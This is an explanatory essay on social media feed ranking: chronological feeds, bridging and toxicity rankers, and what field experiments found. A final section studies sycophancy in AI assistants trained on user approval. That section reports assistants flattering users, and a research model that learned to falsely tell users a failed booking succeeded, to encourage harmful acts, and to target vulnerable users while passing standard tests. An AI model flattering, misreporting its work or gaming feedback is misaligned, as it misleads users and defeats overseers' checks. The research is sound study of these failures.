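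Mosseri's claim about satisfaction matters most, because a sharp fall under a chronological feed would suggest that ranking finds posts people value. His reported remarks give no figure for satisfaction, and there is little independent evidence. The 2018 test supports him, since people hid 50% more posts. In the Twitter audit, however, people wanted the ranked tweets only slightly more than the chronological ones. Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on life satisfaction in either direction, but life satisfaction depends on so many other things that a bad feed might not measurably change it.

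Tests like Meta's also switch people to chronological feeds without their asking. Under the Australian law, most people who switch will be those who expect to like the result, and we can learn little about them from the average response of everyone else. This supports offering the option even if Mosseri is right about the typical user, but it is a weaker argument for making that option the default.

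YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* reports a 2026 poll in which 46% of Americans preferred chronological feeds and 26% preferred algorithmic ones. Among the heaviest users, however, 44% preferred algorithmic feeds and 38% preferred chronological ones.

Heavy social media users may know better what ranking does for them, or they may be the people ranking hooks most effectively. The poll can't distinguish between these explanations. The pattern also may not hold on every platform, since people who had chosen X's chronological feed before the 2023 experiment used X slightly more often than the rest.

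People's stated preferences also differ from their behavior. Three-quarters of the participants in that experiment had been using the ranked feed, even though they could switch to the chronological one with a tap. They were X users in 2023, not Americans in general, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many people would like a chronological feed and never get around to choosing it.

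### What goes when the objective goes

Platforms score posts to increase engagement, but they can also demote a post by lowering its score so that people see it less often. A purely chronological feed has no scores, so the platform can still delete, label or filter out a post but can't demote it. Switching to a chronological feed therefore gives up one of the better-supported kinds of moderation, while ranking posts for a new objective would keep it.

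Removing the ranking objective also removes any selection among posts. A ranking system with a better goal can pick out the one post from a friend that someone would be sorry to miss, while a chronological feed shows it only if the person happens to open the app in time. This matters a lot to someone who follows a thousand accounts but hardly at all to someone who follows a dozen.

People who post would adapt to either a ranked or a chronological feed. In a chronological feed, they gain by posting often and at busy hours. Rewarding that seems less harmful than rewarding them for provoking people, but no experiment on readers alone could test whether it is.

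A chronological feed is easier to verify than a better ranking formula would be, because anyone can check it by reading the timestamps. To check whether a platform ranks for users' long-term benefit, a regulator would need its models and data, along with some agreement about what benefits users. With a chronological feed, the company also doesn't have to defend a judgment about which publishers are reliable, the kind of judgment Facebook repeatedly avoided for fear of looking biased.

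Some of the drawbacks have simple remedies. If the feed in the earlier example showed at most one post per account per day, the ten brands would supply 10 posts and the friends would still supply 9, which would cut the brands' share from 85% to 53%. The rule needs no predictions about anyone, and an outsider could still check whether the feed follows it. But it applies to everything in the feed and is meant to change what people see, so it is a small step from removing the objective toward replacing it.

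## Experiments that ranked posts by a different goal

Researchers have also replaced engagement with other ranking objectives, such as how constructive a post is or whether both parties would approve of it. Most of these experiments found only small benefits, and several of the new rankings work a lot like demotion.

### Reranking without the platform's help

Researchers who can't edit a platform's ranking formula can still reorder the posts it selects. Participants install a browser extension that intercepts posts before they are displayed and sends the text to the researchers' server. A language model or a smaller classifier scores each post, the server reorders the posts, and the browser displays the result. Stray and colleagues gave each of their ranking systems half a second to do this, and made the control group wait just as long so that a slower feed couldn't explain any difference.

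Browser extensions don't work in phone apps, where people do most of their scrolling. They also usually have access to only the first 50 to 100 posts, which the platform has already selected for engagement. Reordering 50 engaging posts by a new goal may reduce engagement only slightly, while using that goal to choose from thousands of posts may reduce it much more.

Researchers can also run these experiments on Bluesky, a smaller rival to X. Bluesky publishes all public posts as a live stream and lets anyone build a feed for other users, so researchers can control the whole ranking process. However, Bluesky's users lean left and may not resemble those on larger platforms.

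### Moving hostile posts down the feed

In *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*, Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023) turned social scientists' survey measures of antidemocratic attitudes into a score for posts and tested it on a fixed feed. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to people's real feeds on X. *Science* published the final version of the second paper in 2025.

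A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including animosity toward the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisanship. A post counted as hostile if it expressed at least four of them. About a tenth of the posts in participants' feeds met that threshold.

The study lasted ten days in the summer of 2024, and the researchers did not change the feeds for the first three days. In one experiment, they moved hostile posts far down the feeds of a random half of the participants. In the other, they added hostile posts that matched the participant's politics. The table compares each group with its own control group.

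| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth toward the other party afterwards (0 to 100) | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| 95% range | 0.2 to 4.1 | −4.8 to −0.2 |
| Warmth when asked in the feed | +3.2 | −2.6 |
| Anger when asked in the feed (0 to 100) | −5.1 | +5.1 |

Two degrees is about as much as American partisans have cooled toward each other in three years. Both ranges almost reach zero, so either effect could be tiny. But the two experiments moved people in opposite directions, as the theory predicts, so chance is a less likely explanation.

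The average participant saw 158 posts a day, so about 17 of them would have been hostile. The first experiment therefore removed roughly 15 hostile posts a day and the second added roughly 4, yet the effects were about the same size. The added posts may have been more prominent, or adding a few hostile posts may affect people as much as removing most of them, but the estimates are too imprecise to tell.

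The effects on anger and sadness had disappeared by the final survey. The researchers measured warmth the day after the experiment ended, so nobody knows how long it lasted. In Scientific American's *Algorithms really do create political polarization*, the psychologist Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello said that such effects might fade or build up over time. The timing was also unusual. ScienceBlog's *Algorithms Can Pull Us Apart* points out that participants were using X in the weeks after an attempt on Donald Trump's life and Joe Biden's withdrawal from the race. In a commentary that Beckwith quotes in *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X's feed can alter political attitudes*, Jennifer Allen and Joshua Tucker warn that findings from one platform or year may not hold for another.

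The two versions of the paper seem to differ on whether showing people fewer hostile posts reduced engagement. In the 2024 version, people shown fewer hostile posts liked 4.2% of posts, compared with 5.0% in the control group, but no difference in engagement was statistically significant. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, which covers the *Science* version, reports that people shown fewer hostile posts spent slightly less time on X and gave slightly fewer likes. In the 2024 version, hostile political posts also drew no more engagement than milder political ones. If that holds generally, a platform could replace hostile political posts with milder ones and lose little engagement.

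### Bridging and the Prosocial Ranking Challenge

Bridging, the rule X uses to choose Community Notes, can also be used to rank a whole feed. The idea is that a post that pleases only one side often does so by attacking the other, while pleasing both takes more careful writing.

Some evidence supports this. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), a review of platforms' experience, cites an internal Facebook study of comments from 2020. The study found that content with a politically mixed audience tended to be of much higher quality than content with a politically uniform one.

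A bridging score needs a rule for combining the two sides' opinions. Suppose Democrats rate post A at 5 out of 5 and Republicans rate it at 2, while post B gets 3 and 4. Both posts average 3.5, so they tie if the score is the average. If the score is the lower of the two ratings, B ranks higher, with a 3 to A's 2, because strong approval from one side can't make up for dislike on the other.

Stray and colleagues tested that rule and four others in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, on Facebook, Reddit and X at the same time. Three of the five ranking systems, or "rankers", came from a competition among researchers. In total, 9,386 people took part for up to six months around the 2024 US election.

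| Ranker | What it did | Change in polarization index (standard deviations) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments with traits such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, but also moved down insults, attacks on groups and moral outrage | −0.042 |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both average Republicans and average Democrats to value | Not significant |
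| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defy stereotypes, such as a liberal taking a conservative position | Not significant |
| Add News | Inserted news on topics that interested the user, from 95 credible outlets with varied politics | −0.044 |
| All five together | | −0.027 |

The first two rankers differ only in the penalty. The second used the formula

score = bridging − ½ × persuasion − ½ × toxicity

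where persuasion covers rhetoric such as moral outrage and scapegoating. Suppose a moving story about a hospital ends by insulting the other party, and scores 0.6 for bridging and 0.5 for each of the other two. A notice about bus times scores 0.2 for bridging and 0 for the others. The first ranker puts the story on top, by 0.6 to 0.2. The second puts the bus notice on top, by 0.2 to 0.1.

A shift of 0.027 standard deviations would take someone from the median to the 51st percentile. On the feeling thermometer, the gap between participants' ratings of the two parties shrank by 1.5 degrees, about as much as it usually grows in two and a half years. It shrank partly because participants felt warmer toward the other party and partly because they felt cooler toward their own.

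The polarization result is also the least secure of the study's main findings. Stray and colleagues planned to examine ten main outcomes. If no ranker had any effect and the ten tests were independent, the chance of at least one result significant at the 5% level would still be 40%. However, all five rankers moved polarization in the same direction, and Piccardi and colleagues had found a similar effect on X.

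Diverse Approval comes closest to the textbook definition of bridging, but its effect on polarization wasn't significant. The ranker relied on a language model's predictions about the average Republican and Democrat, which the researchers hadn't systematically checked, so this isn't a fair test of whether real approval from both sides would work. The rankers' effects also weren't different enough to say that one was better than another.

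### Time and satisfaction under the new rankers

Participants spent 0.37 minutes less a day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes less on Reddit, but 0.32 minutes more on X. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team's own summary, says that nobody knows why the platforms differed. Its title fits the result on X but somewhat overstates the results on Facebook and Reddit, where time spent fell.

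The loss on Facebook was still modest. In the earlier experiment that hid toxic posts, a drop of 1.3 minutes a day was 9% of people's time on Facebook. If people in this study used Facebook about as much, their time there fell by around 2.5%. By comparison, Cunningham and colleagues report that the 2020 switch to a chronological feed cut time on Facebook by 20%.

People's experiences got slightly worse, by 0.038 standard deviations on an index of four questions. The paper's abstract describes this as more reports of negative experiences, but the index also covers meaningful connections and learning something useful, so fewer good experiences could have lowered it. Add News and Challenging Stereotypes account for most of the decline. Both added posts from accounts people didn't follow, and Challenging Stereotypes also removed political posts that people may have wanted.

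The ranker that combined bridging with a toxicity penalty is the most promising of the five because it reduced polarization and had no significant effect on people's experience. Add News reduced polarization about as much, but it made people's experience worse and did not achieve its original purpose of improving their knowledge of the news.

The rankers had no detectable effect on well-being, empathy for the other side or support for political violence, but trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100.

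### Turning down the loudest accounts

Brady, Doyle and colleagues (2026) built three Bluesky feeds for *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, a study published in *Nature*. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, another showed them in chronological order, and the third, called "diversified extremity", reduced the influence of extreme users. For eight weeks around the 2024 election, 2,000 Democrats and Republicans each used one of the three.

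According to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*, the engagement feed showed roughly 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more after it. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) gives a lower figure of 57.3% for political posts after the election. People on the engagement feed came to think their network disliked the other party more, but they didn't post, like or share differently from the other groups.

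The third feed showed less toxicity and outrage than the engagement feed, and after the election its users said they enjoyed Bluesky more. Brady told Kellogg Insight that users didn't get bored and leave, but this is weak evidence about retention because the study required everyone to log in twice a day. The researchers also built the engagement feed themselves, and it is easier to beat than one that a large company has tuned for years.

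Brady also said that the team made no top-down decisions about content. But the paper's supplement describes one classifier that made toxic posts less likely to appear and another that made constructive posts more likely to appear. The feed separately penalized anyone who posted more than five times in 24 hours, which covers about the most active 1% of accounts. So part of the fall in toxicity came from ranking posts by their content, and the study can't show that limiting the most active accounts would have been enough.

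In the published reviews of *Redesigning algorithms*, one referee made a similar point about the original plan, and thought that measuring what each feed displayed was closer to checking that the feeds worked than to a main result. Another warned that the planned sample of 1,600 people was too small to detect the effects on political attitudes that earlier studies had found. Even 2,000 would have been a small sample. The study is therefore better evidence about what people saw, and what they believed about others, than about how they felt toward the other party.

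### Feeds that follow users' values or improve their beliefs

All these feeds reflect researchers' views of what is good for people. Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, let users choose instead. They used the same 19 basic values as the study of X's ranking by Epstein and colleagues. A language model labels the values each post expresses, users set how much to amplify or dampen each value, and the system combines these labels and settings into a score.

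In two experiments, 141 and 250 people saw their own X feed in its usual order and in an order based on their values, without being told which was which. They could tell the two apart, though less easily when the ranking combined more values.

The researchers compared 188 of the new feeds with the originals using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. The average was 0.06, which means the two feeds put a pair of posts in the same order only about 53% of the time. A values feed would be very different from people's current feeds, but the experiments didn't test whether people would be happier with it after a month.

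Few people may bother to set up such controls. Cunningham and colleagues report that on most platforms, only a few percent of people use ranking controls other than following accounts. According to an internal Meta document they cite, 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to switch the feature on, but 35% left them hidden when that was the default. A company would probably have to guess most users' values, so it would keep much of the power that the controls were supposed to give users.

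Users' judgment can also mislead them about what is true. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* describes an experiment by Jason Burton and colleagues in which 500 Americans voted on 72 short posts about politics and society. Another 1,000 people then stated their beliefs on the same topics before and after reading a feed of three posts.

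Feeds that favored posts liked by a person's own political side left people with more polarized and less accurate beliefs than any other method did, but people rated those feeds as more insightful. Bridging brought liberals and conservatives closer on some topics, and a ranking designed to make beliefs more accurate succeeded. Three posts in an online study are very different from a real feed, but the result is a reason not to use satisfaction as the only goal.

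### What platforms have learned from surveys and quality scores

Platforms have tested alternatives to engagement for much longer than academics have. Cunningham and colleagues based their review on the workshop of platform experts that Milli and colleagues cite, and on leaked and published results. Much of the review rests on private experiments that outsiders can't check, and its authors favor wider use of the signals they review.

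The most useful finding from these experiments is that a ranking change can have opposite effects on use in the short and long term. YouTube once lowered the ranking of videos that it classified as trashy or tabloid-style. After three weeks, people were watching 0.5% less, but after three months, watch time had recovered and passed that of a comparison group. Facebook ran roughly the reverse test by removing some quality scores from a random group's ranking, including the penalties for clickbait and for pages stuffed with ads. A month later, these people were seeing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else.

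Companies typically test a change for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it. Tests that short would have led YouTube to reject an improvement and Facebook to launch a change that was a mistake.

Surveys are harder to use, because platforms have to predict most people's answers. One platform said that such predictions typically have a correlation of about 0.2 with real answers, and so explain about 4% of the variation. The wording of the question also matters. When asked if a post was worth their time, nearly everyone gives it 4 or 5 out of 5, so the answers barely separate good posts from excellent ones.

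Even weak predictions of users' survey answers can help. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predictions of whether users would call a post "worth your time" to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. Several platforms have said that such predictions also help retention, but Cunningham and colleagues know of no clear public evidence for this.

Even large ranking changes have typically moved broad outcomes such as well-being and polarization by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. One platform found it could reduce unwanted contact between teenagers and strangers, but that it was much harder to make teenagers happier in general. The small effects in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge are therefore normal for this kind of work.

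### Whether a platform-wide change would do more

Stray and colleagues give three reasons to expect larger effects if a platform adopted their rankers. The ranking would reach people's phones, less polarized users would share less polarizing posts, and authors would have a reason to write differently.

Participants reported doing at least 30% of their social media use on a desktop computer, where the ranker ran. If the effect is proportional to the share of use that a ranker covers, full coverage would multiply it by roughly 3.3 at most. The thermometer gap would then shrink by up to 5 degrees instead of 1.5, and the polarization index by up to 0.09 standard deviations. One-off efforts to reduce polarization, such as a conversation or a quiz, shrink the gap by 5.4 degrees on average, but their effects wear off, whereas a platform could keep a ranking change running indefinitely.

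The third reason could work in either direction. The researchers had planned to reward nuance, but they dropped the nuance classifier because it mostly measured comment length. If a platform had adopted it, people would soon have learned to write longer comments. They could likewise learn to attack their opponents in a compassionate tone.

The drawbacks could also grow, since a platform would apply the new goal to its whole pool of posts. Some members of the team are building open-source feeds for Bluesky, which would at least let people use such rankings on their phones, but the people who choose a bridging feed may not be the ones who most need it.

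### New objectives that act like moderation

In Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, the extension pushed down posts that a classifier judged hostile and left the order of everything else alone. This is demotion, even though the posts broke no rules and the experiment is usually described as a test of a new algorithm. Some of the clearest evidence that reranking reduces hostility between the parties is therefore evidence for a form of moderation.

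Other cases are mixed. The bridging ranker with a toxicity penalty applied one formula to every post it could score, so it counts as a new objective. The version without the penalty had no significant effect on polarization, which hints that demoting bad posts matters as much as promoting good ones. Add News is the main evidence against that, because it worked by adding material. Brady and colleagues' feed combined a rule for all frequent posters with a judgment about which posts are toxic.

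The platforms' own successes, such as clickbait penalties and YouTube's treatment of tabloid-style videos, also target particular kinds of posts. Like moderation, these measures depend on classifiers, which Facebook found unreliable in many languages. They also raise the question of who decides what counts as hostile. But wrongly demoting a post does less harm than wrongly removing it, because people can still see it if they scroll far enough.

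### How these redesigns differ from MSI

Facebook's MSI was also a new objective meant to make people better off, and it looked harmless in tests on readers. Facebook had kept some users on the old ranking for six months. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a 2018 comparison found that MSI raised the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%, and a survey of 100,000 people found no difference in well-being. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge did no better on either measure. The problems with MSI appeared mainly among publishers and political parties, which none of the new experiments could study.

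The best reason to expect a different outcome is that the new rankings reward different things. Under MSI, authors could score well by starting a fight. A bridging score uses information that a comment count leaves out, such as what a post says or whether both sides like it. Authors may learn to fool the classifier, but provoking people no longer raises a post's score automatically.

The measure used to judge a ranker also matters. Facebook would extend a correction to its meaningful social interactions (MSI) metric only if the correction didn't lower MSI too much. Stray and colleagues judged their rankers by surveys of how people felt, and the rankers didn't use the survey responses to rank posts.

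A 2022 Facebook analysis comes closest to combining these features inside a company. Facebook ranked posts using a model that predicted which ones people would dislike, based on signals such as closing a post with the X in its corner. "Worth your time" ratings rose by 3.3%, and views of viral inflammatory posts fell by 8–10%. Facebook therefore judged the ranking by measures other than the feedback used to produce it. Like the other experiments, though, this one tested only readers.

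## How training on user approval produces similar failures in AI assistants

Developers of AI assistants also rely on a proxy. They can't directly observe whether an answer helped someone, so they train the assistant partly on whether people liked the answer.

### From ratings to behavior

Developers start with a language model that has learned to predict text, then train it further on examples of good answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) outlines the next step, reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

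One important signal usually comes from a reward model, which learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. It gives each answer a score, and developers fit the scores so that

chance that people prefer answer A to answer B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If people choose A 60% of the time, A's score has to be about 0.41 higher than B's. After learning from enough comparisons, the reward model can score answers that no person has read.

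Agreement gets in when people compare the answers. Suppose a user says that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, and raters prefer an answer that agrees over one that corrects the mistake 60% of the time. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what training does with such a preference. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) If every agreeing answer scores 0.41 more than every correction, their idealized version of training gives

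odds of agreeing after training = odds before training × e^(0.41 × β)

where β is how hard the training pushes toward high scores. The table starts with a model that agrees with the mistake 30% of the time.

| Training pressure (β) | Agrees, if 60% of raters prefer agreement | Agrees, if 60% of raters prefer correction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 39% | 22% |
| 5 | 76% | 5% |
| 10 | 96% | 1% |

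Training exaggerates raters' mild preferences, in either direction. The effect is smaller when the model rarely agreed with users' mistakes before training. If it had agreed only 0.1% of the time, a pressure of 5 would raise that to just 0.8%.

Training can also produce a sycophantic assistant even when raters reject obvious flattery. Suppose a tenth of the answers that agree with a user's mistake are so crude that raters choose the correction 99 times in 100, but raters prefer the other agreeing answers to the correction 60% of the time. On average, agreeing answers then score slightly lower than corrections. But strong training favors the highest-scoring answers, so at a pressure of 5 the model agrees with the mistake about 75% of the time, almost always in the subtler way.

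### How much raters favor agreement

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) provided early evidence that raters reward agreement. The researchers had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's training data on 23 features, then estimated which features predicted the raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the best predictors. But no feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also rewarded truthfulness.

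They then tested the reward model behind Claude 2, an earlier Anthropic assistant, on 266 misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. A correction that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer scored higher 45% of the time. Each agreeing answer was the best of 4,096 attempts, so typical agreeing answers would probably have scored higher less often. Human raters also preferred the corrections with explanations, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

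Optimizing for this reward model had mixed effects. Some kinds of sycophancy increased during reinforcement learning, but two kinds became less common when Sharma and colleagues instead picked the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers. The model was also sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so ratings can't have been the only cause.

Shapira and colleagues found a similar mixture in newer, public reward models. For each question where the user stated a false belief, they scored 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. When they picked the best-scoring of several answers, agreement became more common on those questions and less common on the rest, as the theory predicts.

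The strongest challenge to blaming raters comes from Meta. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, October 2026) examined three sets of human choices and separated agreement with valid claims from agreement with invalid ones.

| Preferred answer, compared with the rejected one | Anthropic's HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
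| More agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |

The preference for agreement was weak, and it was often strongest when the user was right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that this undermines the simple explanation that people teach assistants to flatter because they generally prefer agreement.

But a weak preference can matter a lot after training. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, close to the rate in the invented example. Many of those wins were deserved, so the example overstates the problem, but a reward model may still learn that agreement is good in general. The Meta researchers raise this possibility but didn't train any models on the three datasets to test it.

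The datasets differed most when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims. In these cases, the more agreeable answer had an advantage of 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena and a disadvantage of 2.3 points in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena is a website where people vote on answers to their own prompts, while Community Alignment recruited raters in five countries to study diverse values. The result fits a conjecture by Shapira and colleagues, who expect more sycophancy when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, because that person may believe the mistaken claim. However, the datasets differ in too many other ways for this comparison to show whether the conjecture is correct.

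Replacing people with AI judges doesn't necessarily help. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A small model trained to follow such instructions agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% when the instructions favored the opposite values. The researchers chose 20 values likely to cause trouble, so a typical set of instructions would probably have less effect.

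### ChatGPT's flattering update of April 2025

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o is the best-documented case of this problem in a real product. GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. OpenAI wrote in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It published a longer, more detailed account on May 2.

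The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including to how feedback, memory and newer data were used. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 1 point and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal makes up 20% of the total, the honest answer wins by 0.90 to 0.66. At 60%, the flattering answer wins by 0.78 to 0.70. Only the weights differ between the two cases, just as Facebook could reverse the order of two posts by changing the points for a comment.

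OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It did not publish the weights or the results of removing one change at a time, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs signal contributed.

Before the release, the model generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests of abilities and behavior, and a small trial suggested that users liked it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's written principles discouraged sycophancy, but none of its required pre-release tests measured it. The company trusted the users' reactions over the testers' unease, a decision it later called wrong.

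*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, draws on accounts from more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers had made many versions of the update and tested a handful with users. One version, "HH", stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to continue conversations and to validate users with over-the-top language.

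The two accounts conflict on how clearly staff identified the problem. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more worried about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the tone team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

OpenAI began releasing HH on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users soon complained that it flattered them absurdly. When one jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. That version, "GG", dated from March, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had suggested that it was also too sycophantic. OpenAI kept it partly because it was better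 at mathematics, science and coding than earlier versions.

People liked HH in the trial but complained about it in public, perhaps because the most vocal users are not typical. Flattery may also be harder to recognize in one's own conversations than in other people's, and trial participants normally see only their own. The trial measured return visits as well as ratings, and both favored HH. Return visits are often a better guide than clicks for feeds, but they didn't reveal this problem.

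### Training on simulated users

Researchers can't ethically let a model learn to manipulate real people, so in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had other language models play the users. They repeatedly trained a small open model, which had already had safety training, on these simulated users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

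In one setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. Simulated users tended to give poor ratings when told about the error, and they couldn't see what the tool had done. The assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to ask whether the user really wanted to travel. In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful and rewarded it for supporting them. After a few rounds of training, the chatbot encouraged them.

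The researchers then had only 2% of the therapy users reward harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to identify those users from descriptions of their character and encourage them, while still giving the others appropriate advice. If a chatbot misbehaved in 80% of its conversations with a group that size, the rate across all users would be only 1.6%, which a company could easily overlook. Standard sycophancy tests showed no change in the model trained this way.

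The experiments show that this kind of training can produce assistants that find and exploit users' weaknesses, but they don't show how often this would happen in a real product. The researchers chose the settings, wrote the instructions for the simulated users, and designed some of those users to reward bad answers.

Williams and colleagues think that paid raters are somewhat safer than users because a model normally has no information about the rater who will judge its answer, so it can only learn tricks that work on raters in general. Users reveal a lot about themselves in conversation, which lets the model learn a different trick for each kind of person.

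### What flattering advice does to people

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) measured how often assistants take the user's side and how this affects people. Across 11 models, assistants affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The study also used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. When the community had said the poster was in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

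An earlier version, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), gives some reasons for caution about these rates. The researchers tested the models between March and August 2025. For the Reddit posts, each model had to give a verdict without explanation. For ordinary advice questions, the rates count only answers that clearly took a side, 885 out of about 3,000 for a typical model.

The experiments on people are more informative. In the most realistic one, 800 Americans discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Half, chosen at random, talked to a version that approved of their behavior, and the rest talked to one that disapproved. The table compares their average answers afterwards.

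| Participant's answer | Approving chatbot compared with disapproving one |
| --- | --- |
| Was in the right | +25% |
| Willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship | −10% |
| Chatbot's answers were of high quality | +9% |
| Trusts the chatbot's competence | +8% |
| Trusts the chatbot's morals | +9% |
| Would use it again for similar questions | +13% |

Two experiments with written scenarios, involving another 1,605 people, had similar results. The researchers told some participants that the advice came from an AI and others that it came from a person. The first group trusted the advice less, but it changed their judgment just as much.

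The main weakness is that the study has no neutral comparison. The researchers instructed one chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite, whatever the user had done. The table therefore compares two extremes. People may prefer a flattering chatbot to a harsh one but not to a fair one, and a developer would normally be choosing between flattering and fair. The researchers considered a neutral version but found that people often took neutral answers as approval.

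The study also measured only what people said immediately after one conversation, so we don't know whether they later apologized less or came back to the chatbot more.

The only evidence on rare but severe harm comes from case reports. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to the hospital and three died. These cases can't show how often the chatbot caused a crisis, since some people would have become ill anyway.

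### Sycophancy in 2026 models

Newer assistants are much better at resisting plain factual pressure. In 2023, the assistant Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when the user asked if it was sure. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reports sycophancy rates between 0% and 6.7% for three small and mid-sized models from 2025 and 2026, using tests like those of Sharma and colleagues, though the sample was small.

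Support for users' plans and opinions has been more persistent. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compares 102 models from 17 companies, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1. Every model gave more reasons for the user's position than against it, and this imbalance showed no trend over time. Some of this support is surely warranted, because many of the plans people ask about are sensible. But if developers had been steadily reducing this kind of flattery, the newest models should have favored the user's position less.

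Progress also isn't steady within one company. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) gives average sycophancy scores of 1.43 for Google's Gemini 2.0 models, 1.83 for Gemini 2.5 and 1.48 for Gemini 3.0.

Such tests usually include no background about the user, but real assistants often have some. Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a one-paragraph profile of the user before each question and tested 14 models, the newest from early 2026. Inappropriate agreement rose in all of them, by 7 percentage points on average. The increase was only 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus but 21.4 points for the older GPT-4o Mini, so developers can evidently greatly reduce it. A profile of somebody else made little difference.

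### What assistants have in common with feeds

Cheng and colleagues compare assistants directly with social media and conclude that companies must look beyond immediate satisfaction. Williams and colleagues make a more technical comparison, noting that feeds also learn repeatedly from users' reactions to their latest output. The researchers expect similar commercial incentives to push assistants the same way.

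A thumbs-up is a proxy for quality, much like a like on Facebook. It is free for the company to collect, but it records approval before the user has acted on the advice. Flattery is one source of error in this proxy because, like a sensational headline, it can make an answer both more popular and worse.

The gap between immediate approval and later benefit may be harder to detect in an assistant than in a feed. In the Twitter audit, researchers found a problem in users' survey answers that they could not see from clicks. But in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants favored flattery in their survey answers too, and they described the approving chatbot as objective or fair about as often as the disapproving one. A developer who replaced thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with a short satisfaction survey might therefore change very little.

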